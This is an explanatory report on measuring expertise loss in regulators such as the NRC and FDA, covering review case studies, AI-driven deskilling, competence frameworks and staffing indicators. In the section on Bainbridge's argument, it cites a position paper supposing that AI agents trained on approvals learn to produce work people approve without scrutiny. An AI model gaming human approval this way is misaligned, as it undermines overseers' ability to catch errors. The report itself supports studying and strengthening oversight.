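# Measuring the loss of expertise in regulatory and oversight agencies

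## What expertise an oversight agency needs, and why its loss is hard to see

An oversight agency is a public body that judges work it rarely does itself. Examples include drug regulators, nuclear safety authorities, bank supervisors, audit offices and inspectors general. A company designs the reactor or runs the drug trial and submits evidence that the product is safe, and the agency's staff decide whether to believe it. Expertise here means the knowledge and practised judgment that let those staff tell sound technical work from faulty work.

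An agency's loss of expertise is easy to see when many of its senior engineers retire in one year. But an agency can also lose expertise while its staff stay the same and sign decisions on time, and this loss is easy to overlook when contractors or AI tools supply the analysis.

### What a reviewer does with a safety analysis

In 2020, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were reviewing a small reactor designed by the company NuScale. Water cools the core, and boron dissolved in the water helps limit the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. After certain faults, an emergency cooling system opens, water boils off the core, and the steam condenses elsewhere in the plant as water with almost no boron in it. If enough of that water later reached the core, the reactor could return to power unintentionally. NuScale concluded in the analysis it submitted that this would not happen.

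Shanlai Lu, one of the NRC's reviewers, did not accept it. In *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, Lu (2020) traced the firm's numbers to their sources. The formula for how much boron escapes with the steam rested on German tests for another type of reactor, with a flow close to 100 times NuScale's boil-off rate, and its values were about half those in two other data sets. When NRC staff used other formulas, their calculations showed a return to power within 72 hours. The firm also relied on a Finnish experiment with about 0.1 metres of water above the fuel, whereas NuScale's design has about 3 metres. The firm had not analysed what would happen if operators injected more water after the emergency system had opened, an omission the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had raised that June. Lu and colleagues ran quick calculations and found that one such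 injection could fill the core with diluted water in under a minute. Lu also remembered that NuScale had earlier won a relaxed review of small leaks by arguing that operators could use one of these same injection systems.

Lu wrote in a personal capacity, and the case ended without a clear verdict. In *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*, NuScale told Greentech Media that the low boron levels came from "an extremely conservative analysis". The advisory committee later found reasonable assurance of safety, though World Nuclear News reported in *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* that a recovery strategy for boron dilution was still among its open items. Whoever was right, the review required more than the physics of boiling water, which a degree can teach. Reviewers learn to ask whether a test rig resembles the plant, or which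 event is missing from a list of events, mostly by reviewing other files.

A reviewer without that habit would have passed the analysis, and the approval would have looked like any other from outside. The danger was starker in 1960, when Frances Kelsey joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and received the application for thalidomide, the sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Kelsey recalled in The Independent that a drug was approved automatically if the reviewer raised no objection within 60 days or forgot the date. A reviewer who noticed nothing would therefore have let thalidomide through on schedule. Kelsey thought the company's claims "too glowing". University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* reports that her colleagues found discrepancies between the German studies and their English translations, and that she found many of the clinical reports "more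 testimonial than scientific". FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that she refused approval for lack of adequate evidence, despite constant pressure from the company.

### Headcount, expertise and performance

Headcount is the number of people an agency employs. Performance is what the agency gets done, including the licences it decides, the inspections it completes and the errors it catches. Staff expertise affects performance, and people often infer it from either headcount or performance.

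Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, counts headcount among the crudest measures of what an agency can do, because it leaves open the question "The capacity to do what?" The Federal Communications Commission may manage the radio spectrum comfortably with 1,500 people, while the Postal Service's 330,000 mail carriers probably could not do it at all. Performance can also mislead, because an agency may have an ability that it chooses not to use or that the law stops it from using, and two agencies with equally able staff will perform differently if one has twice as many files to handle. By the same reasoning, a lighter workload or a better tool can maintain performance while expertise falls.

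Expertise has two parts, and neither can replace the other. Staff bring scientific and technical knowledge from their education and earlier careers. Bednar quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who writes that officials also learn on the job "what works and what doesn't when ferreting out information" and which evidence to trust. Bednar estimates the first part from the share of staff with a college education and the second from average length of service, which are about the best measures that personnel records allow. But length of service can overstate expertise, because it counts all of a reviewer's years, even if they last did an independent calculation fifteen years ago.

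This kind of judgment takes a long time to develop. At the Hanford nuclear site, where the US Department of Energy is cleaning up decades of weapons waste, federal staff who oversee certain large projects can take up to ten years to qualify. Officials there told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, that someone with two to five years' service may still count as a "new hire", according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 20*.

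### Four routes of erosion

After the Bureau of Land Management, which manages US public lands, announced in 2019 that it would move its headquarters from Washington to Colorado, the headquarters lost 34 percent of its employees with more than 25 years of experience. Bednar relates that staff told reporters the agency then struggled to evaluate regulatory and legislative proposals. Departures have since grown much larger at some agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where a commissioner counted 510 departures and 59 hires in 16 months, as FedScoop reported in *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

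Staff can lose expertise without leaving if they stop practising. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, defines deskilling as losing a skill one once had through sustained disuse while AI does the work. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they erode the skill. The paper also calls deskilling the most visible way AI can harm learning, because people who once passed an assessment now do worse on it. That is true of a medical school, which examines its students, but an agency that has never examined its reviewers has no earlier scores for comparison.

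An agency can lose expertise because newcomers never learn the work. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), an interview study of software engineers, junior staff described how AI had taken over the simple tasks they would once have failed at and learned from. One had "only seen the good examples" and could not say what a bad one would look like. That is a serious gap for someone whose job will be to recognise bad examples. An experiment found that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their capacity to do so. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) accepts this for people who already have the capacity, but argues that in those who start their careers with AI, the unwillingness turns over time into "capacity that never forms". No individual's skill declines in such a case, so comparing the same people before and after would show no change.

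Agencies can lose expertise when work moves to contractors or software. According to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, FDA officials told a 2026 conference that staff had spent about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review, and that the agency's AI tool, Elsa, was sharply reducing this. Much of that work was surely drudgery, but some of it may also have taught new reviewers what a normal file looks like. The shift is hard to undo. *AI Debris* (2026), on what failed AI systems leave behind, notes that organisations expect the old capability to return once they remove a system, but then find they lack skilled staff and confidence in human decisions.

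Outside observers tend to list causes of lost expertise that appear in personnel and contract records. The Volcker Alliance's *Workforce and Expertise* programme, which studies the US federal workforce, names attrition, politicization, outsourcing and technological displacement. It doesn't mention that remaining staff can fall out of practice or fail to develop their skills, though outsourcing and software can cause both problems.

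### Assisted and unaided performance

Assisted performance is how well staff detect errors with their usual AI tool, and unaided skill is how well the same staff detect them without it. The two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose 100 errors reach an agency. Its tool flags 80 of them, and its reviewers, working alone, would find 60 percent of any batch. If the tool and the reviewers miss errors independently of each other, and the reviewers act on every correct flag, they also catch 12 of the 20 errors the tool missed, so the agency catches 92. Some years later, a better tool flags 95, but the reviewers' unaided detection rate has dropped to 20 percent. They now catch one of the remaining five, and the agency's total rises to 96. But when the tool is down, or the errors are of a type it wasn't built to detect, the agency will catch 20 in 100, down from 60.

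Nothing an agency normally publishes would show the change. The NRC's performance report for the second quarter of fiscal year 2026 charts review times against schedule, inspection hours completed and staffing against budget. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, the NRC's chief AI officer has said that success with AI should mean less administrative work for inspectors and faster access to information for technical reviewers. She added that the quality and independence of decisions must not suffer, but the signs of success she listed concern time and access. An AI tool improves those figures. Applicants have such tools too. A Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up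 nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Kelsey's first warning was the tone of the application, and an AI-drafted application may well give fewer such clues.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people performed better while they had generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes a disadvantage, once they lost it. Those findings are mostly about short periods of use. The evidence on whether working professionals lose unaided skill is thinner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) counts one contested observational study of colonoscopy, a precedent from aviation, and a set of small or correlational findings, and contrasts them with a long record of earlier technologies that did no such harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the result depends more on how people use AI than on whether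 they have it, but concedes that assistants designed to withhold answers have so far prevented losses without leaving people better than they would have been with no AI.

An agency cannot tell whether its expertise is declining or safe just from having bought a tool or from seeing good output. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a single score taken while the tool is in use cannot show whether a workflow preserves skill or depletes it.

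### Bainbridge's argument

The concern that automation erodes expertise predates AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and flight decks where designers had automated whatever they could and left human operators to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Taking over requires skill at the controls and the ability to diagnose a fault, and both depend on use. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be out of practice when they have to take over. Taking over also requires more skill than average, because it happens when something unusual is wrong.

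Several of her other points apply almost unchanged to a reviewing agency. The first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control. Requiring operators to keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and the same must be true of sign-off sheets. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in human training.

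Other parts of Bainbridge's argument apply less well to agency reviewers. Bainbridge relied on the finding that nobody can effectively watch a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour, and on emergencies that leave only seconds to respond. A reviewer with a safety analysis has weeks and can look things up or ask a colleague, although the extra time does not help a reviewer who no longer knows what to look up.

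Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve an agent's work all day have fewer occasions to seek evidence or doubt a conclusion, and so lose the faculties they are supposed to use when approving it. They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce work that people approve without much scrutiny. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. The position paper draws its evidence from laboratory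 studies, self-reports and other industries, and has no measurements from oversight agencies.

Law and policy have mostly assumed that overseers are competent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene only with both the control to act and the understanding to see that action is needed, and that badly designed oversight gives an illusion of control. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, proposes asking whether the human could still do the job without the AI.

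### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators, such as accidents, drug withdrawals, bank collapses and the critical audits that follow them, change after oversight has failed. Leading indicators change before the failure. An agency's speed and backlog are neither, because both can improve throughout the period in which expertise declines.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several early warning signs to look for in people who supervise AI: review times that drop while approval rates stay constant, less frequent disagreement with the system, fewer requests for further evidence as the stakes rise, and failure to notice deliberately planted ("seeded") errors. Most of these are ambiguous, since reviewers should disagree less with a tool that has improved, and the agency bought the tool to save time. Seeded errors are more informative because the tester knows the right answer. Mitchell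 and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that staff may adjust their behavior to the measure once managers judge them by it.

Measuring a loss of expertise takes several steps, and each answers a different question.

| Step | Question it answers | Type of indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the judgments to measure | Which errors must staff be able to catch? | None; it fixes the target |
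| Count who leaves and who stays | Is experience going faster than the agency can replace it? | Leading |
| Compare staffing figures with errors caught | Do the staffing figures predict anything about detection? | A check on the staffing figures |
| Measure the in-house share of analysis | Do staff still practise the work? | Leading |
| Test staff without their AI tools | Can staff still find errors on their own? | Leading, if repeated |
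| Set warning levels | How far can skill fall before retraining comes too late? | Turns a score into an alarm |
| Audit from outside | Does the agency's own account hold up? | Often lagging |

How much notice an agency needs from a leading indicator depends on how long it takes to train a replacement. Two years' notice would be enough for an office that can train a reviewer in one year, but about eight years too short at Hanford, where qualifying can take ten.

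## Deciding which judgments to measure

Some overseers at Hanford need ten years to qualify in one kind of work, and they would still be beginners at reviewing a drug trial. So nobody can say how expert an agency is without first specifying the kind of work. Bednar's comparison of the Federal Communications Commission with the Postal Service also applies in reverse, since the commission's staff would struggle to deliver 162 million pieces of mail a day. Bednar proposes measuring one type of activity at a time.

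For an oversight agency, the activity to measure is catching errors in other people's technical work, but this is still too broad to treat as a single skill. The same staff may be good at spotting a faulty calculation and poor at noticing that a firm has left out an accident.

### From decisions to people

The agency starts by listing the decisions where a wrong answer could do serious harm and nobody later in the process is likely to correct it. It also lists decisions made by default, such as the automatic drug approvals of Frances Kelsey's day.

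For each decision, staff then list the errors they would have to catch. Each error has to be specific enough that someone could plant it in a file and see who finds it, such as "a formula taken from experiments at a much higher flow than the plant's" rather than "weak thermal analysis." Past files are a good source because they contain reviewers' questions to applicants, advisory committees' objections and defects discovered after approval. They will not contain the errors that a new technology introduces, so the agency has to revise the list when the industry changes.

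The next step is to identify the knowledge needed to catch each error, which job titles may not reveal. Someone in Kelsey's office had to be able to read German to catch the discrepancies in the translated thalidomide studies. A record of job titles and degrees would hardly have shown that such a person worked there.

The agency then matches the knowledge to occupations (the job categories in its personnel records) and to people by name. The occupations connect the map to staffing data the agency already keeps. It also needs names because two people in the same occupation can have quite different skills. Finally, the agency marks every error that only one or two people can catch.

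Naming someone as able to find a given type of error requires evidence. Having found one in a real file within the past couple of years is fair evidence, while having once taken a course is weak evidence. A seeded-error test without AI tools would be better than either.

### A ten-person reactor review unit

A hypothetical unit reviews safety analyses for new reactors. Its members A to G are nuclear engineers, and A heads the unit. H and I are materials engineers, and J specializes in how operators perform in emergencies. The errors listed under the coolant leak resemble the ones Shanlai Lu raised in the NuScale review.

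| Decision | Error staff must catch | Knowledge needed | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the analysis of a coolant leak | A formula applied outside the conditions of the original tests | Experiments on boiling and steam flow | A, B |
| Accept the analysis of a coolant leak | A test rig that differs from the plant in a way that matters | How test results scale up to a full-size plant | B |
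| Accept the analysis of a coolant leak | A harmful event missing from the firm's list | Plant operation and past incidents | A, C, J |
| Accept the analysis of a coolant leak | A wrong input to the firm's computer model | Building and running an independent model | B, D |
| Accept the inspection plan for the reactor vessel | A crack growth rate too low for the steel | Metal fatigue and radiation damage | H, I |
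| Accept the emergency instructions | A step that operators could not finish in time | Human performance under stress | J |

Personnel records would list seven nuclear engineers. Three of them, E, F and G, are not in the last column. They handle routine files competently but would miss all six errors. Headcount would fall by 10 percent if either E or B resigned. Without E, the unit could still catch everything it can now. Without B, nobody could judge whether a test rig resembles the plant, and there would be only one person able to catch each of two other types of error. The obvious precaution is to have E work beside B on the next file that relies on a test rig.

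An agency that uses AI tools needs two lists of names in the last column for each error, one of people who can catch it with the tools and one of people who can catch it without them. Suppose D finds wrong inputs only with software that compares the firm's model with earlier applications. D then counts towards the unit's assisted performance but not its unaided skill, and B is the only person who can catch that error without the software.

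### Mission-critical occupations

US agencies already do part of this under guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources department. OPM's *Workforce Planning Guide* (2022) explains how to choose mission-critical occupations, those an agency needs to carry out its main duties. An agency reviews its strategy, lists the occupations the strategy depends on, and rates from 1 to 10 how badly a shortage in each would affect its mission commitments, strategic goals, legal requirements and public safety. The average of the four ratings is the impact score. A second score, also from 1 to 10, covers criteria such as specialised knowledge, difficulty of hiring and expected retirements. One of the guide's prompts concerns "limited bench strength", meaning few people who can do the work, which comes close to marking the errors that depend on one person.

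Averaging the ratings works badly for a safety regulator. An occupation that rates 10 for public safety and 3 on the other three criteria averages 4.75, so it ranks below one that rates 5 on all four.

OPM's multi-factor model takes the mission-critical occupations an agency has already chosen and ranks them by their risk of a skills gap, which GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2023) defines as too few people, people without the right skills, or both. According to *Federal Strategic Human Capital Management Tools, Flexibilities and Authorities* (2021), the 2015 version used two-year retention, quit rate, retirement rate and applicant quality. The 2022 guide lists six factors: two-year retention, separation rate, retirement eligibility, time to hire, staffing gaps and an index of staff engagement. It no longer includes applicant quality, which was the closest either version came to measuring what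 people can do.

OPM's *Closing Skill Gaps Initiative Closeout Report* says that 18 of 21 participating agencies have improved on at least one of the four original factors since 2015. That standard is easy to meet by chance. If each factor were as likely to improve as to worsen, independently of the others, about 94 percent of agencies, or roughly 20 of the 21, would improve on at least one.

### The nuclear regulators' framework

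The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes nuclear safety standards for its member states, gives regulators a more detailed framework in *Managing Regulatory Body Competence*. The framework defines competence as the combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes that a person needs for a particular job. It sorts 18 areas of competence into four quadrants: law and regulation, technical disciplines, regulatory practices such as inspection, and personal abilities such as analytical thinking.

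Under the framework, a regulator should also be a "knowledgeable customer" of any work it buys in, able to specify the work, supervise it and technically review the results. The same standard would suit a regulator that gets its analysis from an AI tool, since technical review of the output is the ability most at risk.

Regulators can apply the framework through the IAEA's *Methodology for the Systematic Assessment of the Regulatory Competence Needs* (SARCoN). Managers list each unit's functions and the tasks that follow from them. They rate the competence each task requires as basic, medium (enough for routine cases) or high (enough for more sophisticated ones), then assign tasks to positions and positions to people. Staff rate their own competence on the same scale, and the gap is how far their rating falls below the required level.

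On this scale, E, F and G in the hypothetical unit would be medium. Under the method, the deepest technical knowledge usually belongs in the lower positions that do the work, while managers need an overall understanding. That is a reason to check A's place in the table, since a unit head may keep a reputation for judging formulas long after they stop reading files. Without A, the unit would depend on B alone to catch the formula error too.

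SARCoN's weakness is that it relies on "honest self-assessment". A reviewer who has never realised that a test rig can mislead will rate themselves too high even when honest. IAEA recommends that managers discuss the ratings with staff, which should clear up misunderstandings about the scale, but a manager may not realise that a rig can mislead either. SARCoN's sample competences are also mostly subjects to understand, such as the fundamentals of a scientific field, and a person can understand a subject and still pass a faulty file. If managers listed two or three specific errors to look for in each task, staff could rate themselves against those.

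### How often agencies fail at this step

GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025) compared departments' planning documents with 15 practices drawn from OPM's guide and GAO's own principles. It covered the five non-military departments with the most cybersecurity staff. The Department of Homeland Security fully followed 14 of the practices, and the other four departments were much less consistent. Three of the five (Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce) had fully identified their mission-critical cybersecurity occupations. Only Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had fully forecast the skills they would need.

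Treasury forecast its needs by occupational code without naming specific skills, yet GAO still credited it with a full analysis of the gap between supply and demand. An agency can apparently satisfy that practice by comparing numbers of staff. Most departments attributed their shortcomings partly to the fact that their component bureaus, rather than the department, manage cybersecurity staff. GAO treats this as a fault because OPM intends departments to do the planning. But the bureau is probably the better place to map errors to people, since colleagues there know who can do what. Cybersecurity staff mostly protect their own departments' systems, so the results are only a rough guide to agencies that judge outsiders.

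The Defense Department's financial staff are closer to oversight, because they account for the department's money and oversee contractors who do some of the same work. In 2024, GAO assessed them against its five principles for strategic workforce planning. As FedManager's *DOD Not Properly Managing Financial Workforce, Puts Audit in Jeopardy* lists them, an agency should:

- involve top management, employees and other stakeholders;
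- determine which critical skills it needs;
- develop strategies to close gaps in those skills;
- use existing workforce flexibilities to support the strategies;
- monitor and evaluate the results.

The department met three of these and only partly met the two about critical skills. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* found that the department did not know how many contractors worked on its finances or what they did. GAO recommended a strategy for finding out what they did. The department disagreed, saying that contractors determine the specific skills, which is hard to reconcile with being a knowledgeable customer.

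The omission matters more when an agency is shrinking. According to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026), a later GAO report on the department's civilian job cuts discusses agencies including the Defense Contract Audit Agency and the Defense Finance and Accounting Service. If the department still has no record of what its contractors do, it cannot tell whether the civilians who left were the last people able to check the contractors' work.

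OPM has had similar trouble with its own staff. After an independent assessment found skills gaps at OPM in 2022, GAO asked the agency for an action plan, which would have to list OPM's mission-critical occupations. In March 2025, OPM replied that the change of administration had affected the work and that it was reassessing how to proceed.

### Broad occupations or specific tasks

Occupations are easy to measure because the records already exist. OPM standardises job categories across the government, so people in the same occupation have similar duties. Bednar could therefore search the official job descriptions for phrases such as "developing regulations" and identify comparable staff in 261 agencies over 24 years.

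But a category broad enough for comparison can hide the differences that matter to a reviewer. The government's first effort to close skills gaps identified five government-wide occupations and one area covering all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. B, E and a botanist would all fall into that area.

Rating people on specific tasks gives a more accurate picture but takes much more work. Rating ten people in each of the IAEA's 18 areas takes 180 judgments, and dividing the areas into individual skills multiplies that number. The IAEA concedes that the exercise may take a great deal of staff time, and lets regulators choose between broad areas and specific skills, and between individuals and whole units. Results are also hard to compare across countries, because each regulator writes its own competences and levels, so a "high" rating may not mean the same thing everywhere.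 The map also goes out of date quickly, and an old one can do harm if managers rely on the names of people who have left or fallen out of practice.

A large agency will probably have to do both. It can track occupations everywhere, every year, and map errors to the named people who could catch them only where a missed error could kill someone or cause a bank to fail. If the map also records each person's occupation, the agency can check one measure against the other. If the hypothetical unit grows from seven nuclear engineers to nine but B is still the only person who can judge a test rig, the count of engineers is a poor guide to that skill.

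The version with names has to stay confidential, because a regulated firm could use it to decide whom to hire away. The agency could still publish the totals. For the unit above, these would be six types of error, two of which depend on a single person and three on a pair.

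## Counting who leaves and who stays

An agency that knows which people can catch which errors still needs to know how fast it is losing those people. Personnel records are the obvious source because every agency keeps them, they go back years, and in the United States outsiders can download much of the data. The records list a person's occupation and length of service, but not whether that person can tell a sound safety analysis from a faulty one. Any figure computed from them is therefore a proxy for expertise, and whether it predicts missed errors has to be tested separately.

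### Six staffing indicators

| Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Separation rate | Staff who left in a period ÷ average headcount in that period |
| Replacement ratio | Staff hired ÷ staff who left |
| Vacancy rate | Unfilled posts ÷ posts the agency needs |
| Share eligible to retire | Staff who can retire by a given date ÷ headcount |
| Experience stock | Total years of service of everyone in the unit |
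| Credential share | Staff with a relevant doctorate or licence ÷ headcount |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had 2,903 staff at the end of 2024 and 2,477 on 10 January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Over that period 522 people left, a separation rate of 19.4 percent based on the average staff of 2,690. The agency hired 69 people, or 0.13 for each person who left (the replacement ratio).

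Dividing by average headcount works well when an agency changes slowly, but exaggerates the rate of loss when it shrinks quickly. The Department of Education lost 2,322 people, or 54 percent of the staff it had at the end of 2024. GAO puts the rate at 70 percent because it divides by the average headcount, which fell as people left. By this method, a department that lost everybody and hired nobody would have a rate of 200 percent. Other reports divide by the starting headcount, so two published rates may not be comparable.

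An overall rate also doesn't show who left. It would be the same whether the hypothetical reactor unit lost E or B. Agencies get a more accurate picture by calculating the rate separately for each occupation and seniority band, and by publishing the counts too, since one resignation from a group of three looks large as a percentage.

GAO counts a move to another agency as a separation, which suits a measure of lost expertise because the old agency loses its reviewer whether that person transfers or leaves government. In the UK, an official who changes departments remains in the civil service, so a turnover rate for the whole service would miss the department's loss.

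The share of staff eligible to retire gives the earliest notice of the six measures, but eligible people may stay for years. The share also falls when they do retire, because the remaining staff are younger, so the measure improves just as the agency loses its experienced people.

### Why average tenure misleads

Bednar used average length of service to estimate what officials learn on the job, which is reasonable over two decades of ordinary turnover. But when an agency shrinks suddenly, the average can rise even as expertise is lost.

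Suppose a unit has 40 staff with 2 years' service, 40 with 12 years and 20 with 30 years. Together they have 80 + 480 + 600 = 1,160 years of service, a mean of 11.6 each. Then 25 of the staff with 2 years and 5 of those with 30 years leave, taking 50 and 150 years of service with them.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 | 70 | −30% |
| Mean tenure (years) | 11.6 | 13.7 | +18% |
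| Experience stock (years) | 1,160 | 960 | −17% |
| Staff with more than 10 years | 60 | 55 | −8% |
| Staff with 2 years | 40 | 15 | −63% |

A manager who looked only at mean tenure would think the unit had become more experienced, though nobody in it had learned anything new. Mean tenure can also fall when no experience is lost. If the original unit had kept everyone and hired 50 trainees, its mean tenure would have dropped to 7.7 years.

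Refilling the posts does not restore the stock. If the unit replaces all 30 leavers with beginners, headcount returns to 100, the replacement ratio is 1 and there are no vacancies, but the experience stock is still 960 years. Each person who stays adds a year of service annually, so the 100 staff would need two years without further departures to make up the 200 years lost.

The experience stock is also flawed because it treats 15 people with two years each as equal to one person with 30. At Hanford, where some overseers need ten years to qualify, those 15 could not do the work. An agency should therefore also count the staff who have served longer than the job takes to learn. If the job takes ten years to learn in the hypothetical unit, the loss looks mild, at 5 of the 60 people who had served that long. But the unit will have trouble later, because only 15 juniors are left to succeed the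 other 55.

### Federal Workforce Data

The main public source for such counts in the United States is Federal Workforce Data, a website that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in January 2026 to replace FedScope. Agencies send their files within five business days of the end of each month, and OPM checks them and publishes the results early the following month. OPM says FedScope's releases ran six months or more behind, which seriously limited their use as a warning.

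One set of files lists everyone employed at the end of each month, and another lists hires, departures and promotions. Users can sort both by agency, subagency and a four-digit occupation code. The site also has data on retirement eligibility, administrative leave and performance ratings, which FedScope lacked, but OPM has dropped data on sex, race, ethnicity and disability. An outsider can now calculate most of the six indicators for a given agency, but not the vacancy rate, because the files describe employees and not the posts an agency needs.

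Writing for the Pew Research Center, DeSilver (2026) points out in *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* that the data leave out the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, and all agencies of Congress, which include GAO. DeSilver also found that nearly half of the December 2025 records gave no pay or job location.

Newcomers are especially hard to count when length of service is redacted. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, tried to count them among the Energy Department's physical scientists. The records showed 116 people with less than a year's service in 2024 and 12 in 2025. But OPM had withheld the length of service of more than 200 of the department's employees in 2025, so the true number for that year could be much higher.

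Even a complete record of service can be a poor measure of expertise, because the length-of-service field counts all federal service, not just years in the specialty. A lawyer who joined the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) last spring after 20 years at the Department of Agriculture is recorded as having 20 years of service. An engineer who comes to the NRC after 25 years of designing reactors in industry is recorded as having no service.

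Headcounts were also slow to show departures in 2025 because of that year's deferred resignation programme. Government employees who agreed to leave stopped working but were still counted while on paid leave, which lasted until 30 September for most and until 31 December for some of those retiring. Zhang reports that NASA's loss since the start of the administration was 12 percent in the data up to December and doubled to 24 percent when the January figures arrived. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) probably shows the same effect. DeSilver reports that it shrank by 13.7 percent up to December, and GAO reports a fall of 23.7 percent up to 10 January. The new figures on administrative leave should help users spot such cases sooner.

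Analysts can get very different answers from the same database. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* reports that the food inspection occupation shrank by more than half between September 2024 and January 2026. DeSilver reports that it lost 349 people between December 2024 and December 2025. The few months' difference in dates hardly explains the gap, and anyone using either number should check the original files and OPM's notes on missing data.

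### The 1,235 people who left OPM

OPM's own losses are unusually well documented. GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026) sorted 1,235 people who left between December 2024 and March 2026 into bands by length of service. GAO used the public files because OPM would not answer its questions. It reports only the bands, so the table below assumes a typical number of years for each.

| Length of service | People who left | Share of leavers | Assumed years each | Share of all years lost |
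|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 185 | 15% | 1 | 1% |
| 2–5 years | 199 | 16% | 3.5 | 4% |
| 6–10 years | 149 | 12% | 8 | 6% |
| 11–20 years | 271 | 22% | 15.5 | 22% |
| 21–30 years | 205 | 17% | 25.5 | 28% |
| 31 years or more | 226 | 18% | 33 | 39% |

Multiplying people by years in each row and adding the results gives about 19,000 years of service. The 226 people in the last row took 39 percent of it with them, and the 185 newest took 1 percent. The least certain assumption is the 33 years of service for each person in the last row, because that band has no upper limit. The row's share would be 38 percent at 31 years and 41 percent at 36, so the choice makes little difference.

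GAO published this table only for the employees who left. Without the same table for those who stayed, we can't conclude that OPM lost 39 percent of its experience. Other figures suggest that the oldest and youngest groups both shrank. The number of employees aged 60 or over fell by 49 percent, and 41 percent of staff under 30 left.

OPM also lost staff in its own oversight office, Merit System Accountability and Compliance, which shrank by 41 percent in full-time equivalents between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, OPM proposed taking over laid-off federal employees' appeals from the body that now hears them, saying this would be more efficient.

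### Losses at the regulators

DeSilver counts 192,562 departures and 263,433 hires across the government in 2024, or 1.37 hires for each departure. In 2025 there were 348,219 departures and 116,912 hires, or 0.34 hires for each departure. GAO's totals are slightly higher because it asked the agencies directly and its period runs into January 2026.

| Agency | Staff, Dec 2024 | Staff, Jan 2026 | Left | Hired | Separation rate | Replacement ratio |
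|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 2,903 | 2,477 | 522 | 69 | 19.4% | 0.13 |
| EPA | 16,990 | 12,956 | 4,463 | 429 | 29.8% | 0.10 |
| Health and Human Services (includes the FDA) | 93,035 | 74,795 | 21,438 | 2,884 | 25.5% | 0.13 |
| 22 large agencies together | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | 377,722 | 127,360 | 17.6% | 0.34 |

The rows for all three regulators have a higher separation rate and a much lower replacement ratio than the total. Heavy hiring at the Department of Homeland Security raises the overall replacement ratio. GAO counts the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only as part of its parent department, so the 25.5 percent is a poor guide to departures among drug reviewers, who may have left at a quite different rate from the department's other staff.

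Counts of departures from the NRC differ. Commissioner Bradley Crowell counted 510 in 16 months, fewer than GAO counted in little more than a year. GAO includes temporary staff, transfers and deaths, which Crowell may have left out. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, counted more than 400 departures and 63 hires in 2025. The replacement ratio hardly differs between these counts, at about 0.16 or lower in each.

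Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Crowell told senators the NRC's leavers included "many senior executives and subject matter experts". The NRC has published a list of the posts held by staff on deferred-resignation leave, which is more useful than either a departure rate or a description like Crowell's. The list includes six senior resident inspectors in one region, a senior reactor systems engineer, and a senior adviser on civil and structural engineering. A manager with a map of errors and their reviewers could use such a list to check which errors no longer had a reviewer.

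According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the SEC lost 871 people in fiscal year 2025, or 18 percent of its starting headcount. The loss was about 19 percent of average headcount, close to the NRC's rate. Losses by division ranged from 12 percent in economic and risk analysis to 24 percent in investment management, which oversees mutual funds. The chief accountant's office lost 10 of its 43 people. The SEC also made 88 temporary promotions, each for up to 120 days, to cover critical gaps. These posts appear filled in the records, though the people in them may still be learning the job.

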